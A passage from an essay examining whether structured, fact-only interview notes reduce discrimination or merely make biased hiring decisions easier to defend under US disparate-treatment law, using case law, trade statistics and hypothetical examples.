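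The sample leaves out every dispute that the parties settled, and employers with indefensible interviews have good reason to settle. The opinions are also doubtful evidence of what decided a case, because judges write them after reaching a verdict, to justify it. Judges may emphasise whatever supports their ruling, such as the employer's orderly questions when it wins or its failures to standardise when it loses. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that judges may not identify the real causes of bias.

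Later figures do little to settle the matter because they don't distinguish structured interviews from unstructured ones. According to ERE's *Busted a decades worth of data on EEOC/OFCCP action on assessments*, a trade article on the enforcement of American discrimination law, plaintiffs won 28% of trials about selection devices and 68% of those about the selection process. An interview could fall under either heading.

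### How a factual record can defend a biased decision

Courts have objected to subjective interviews because they make discrimination easy and because a candidate can't contest a reason as vague as "not a good fit". In *Reynolds v. Sheet Metal Workers Local 102*, a 1980 case about an apprenticeship programme, the court criticised undefined criteria and interviewers' judgements that nobody could review. Factual notes give the candidate something specific to dispute, but they make discrimination harder only if they change how interviewers judge.

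An employer could therefore win more cases without discriminating any less. Suppose two companies each reject ten women because they are women, and all 20 sue. The first company, whose files are full of adjectives, loses six cases, while the second, whose notes are factual, loses two. Someone counting verdicts would wrongly conclude that the second company discriminated less.

Under the law on disparate treatment, once a candidate has made an initial case, the employer must give a legitimate reason for its decision and some evidence for it, but it doesn't have to prove that the reason relates to the job. If the support-team candidate sued, the company could produce the note that she twice began answering before the interviewer had finished, which is true and has nothing to do with her sex. She would then have to show that this wasn't the real reason. If the interviewer had written "abrasive",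 she could at least have asked whether he used that word about men, but the fact-only form removed that clue to his prejudice when it removed the insult.

Her lawyer could compare her form with those of the men. If the interviewer wrote down everyone's interruptions, the lawyer might find a man who also interrupted twice and still got a 4, which would be much better evidence than an adjective. But if the interviewer wrote down only women's interruptions, the lawyer would need recordings of the interviews to find that man.
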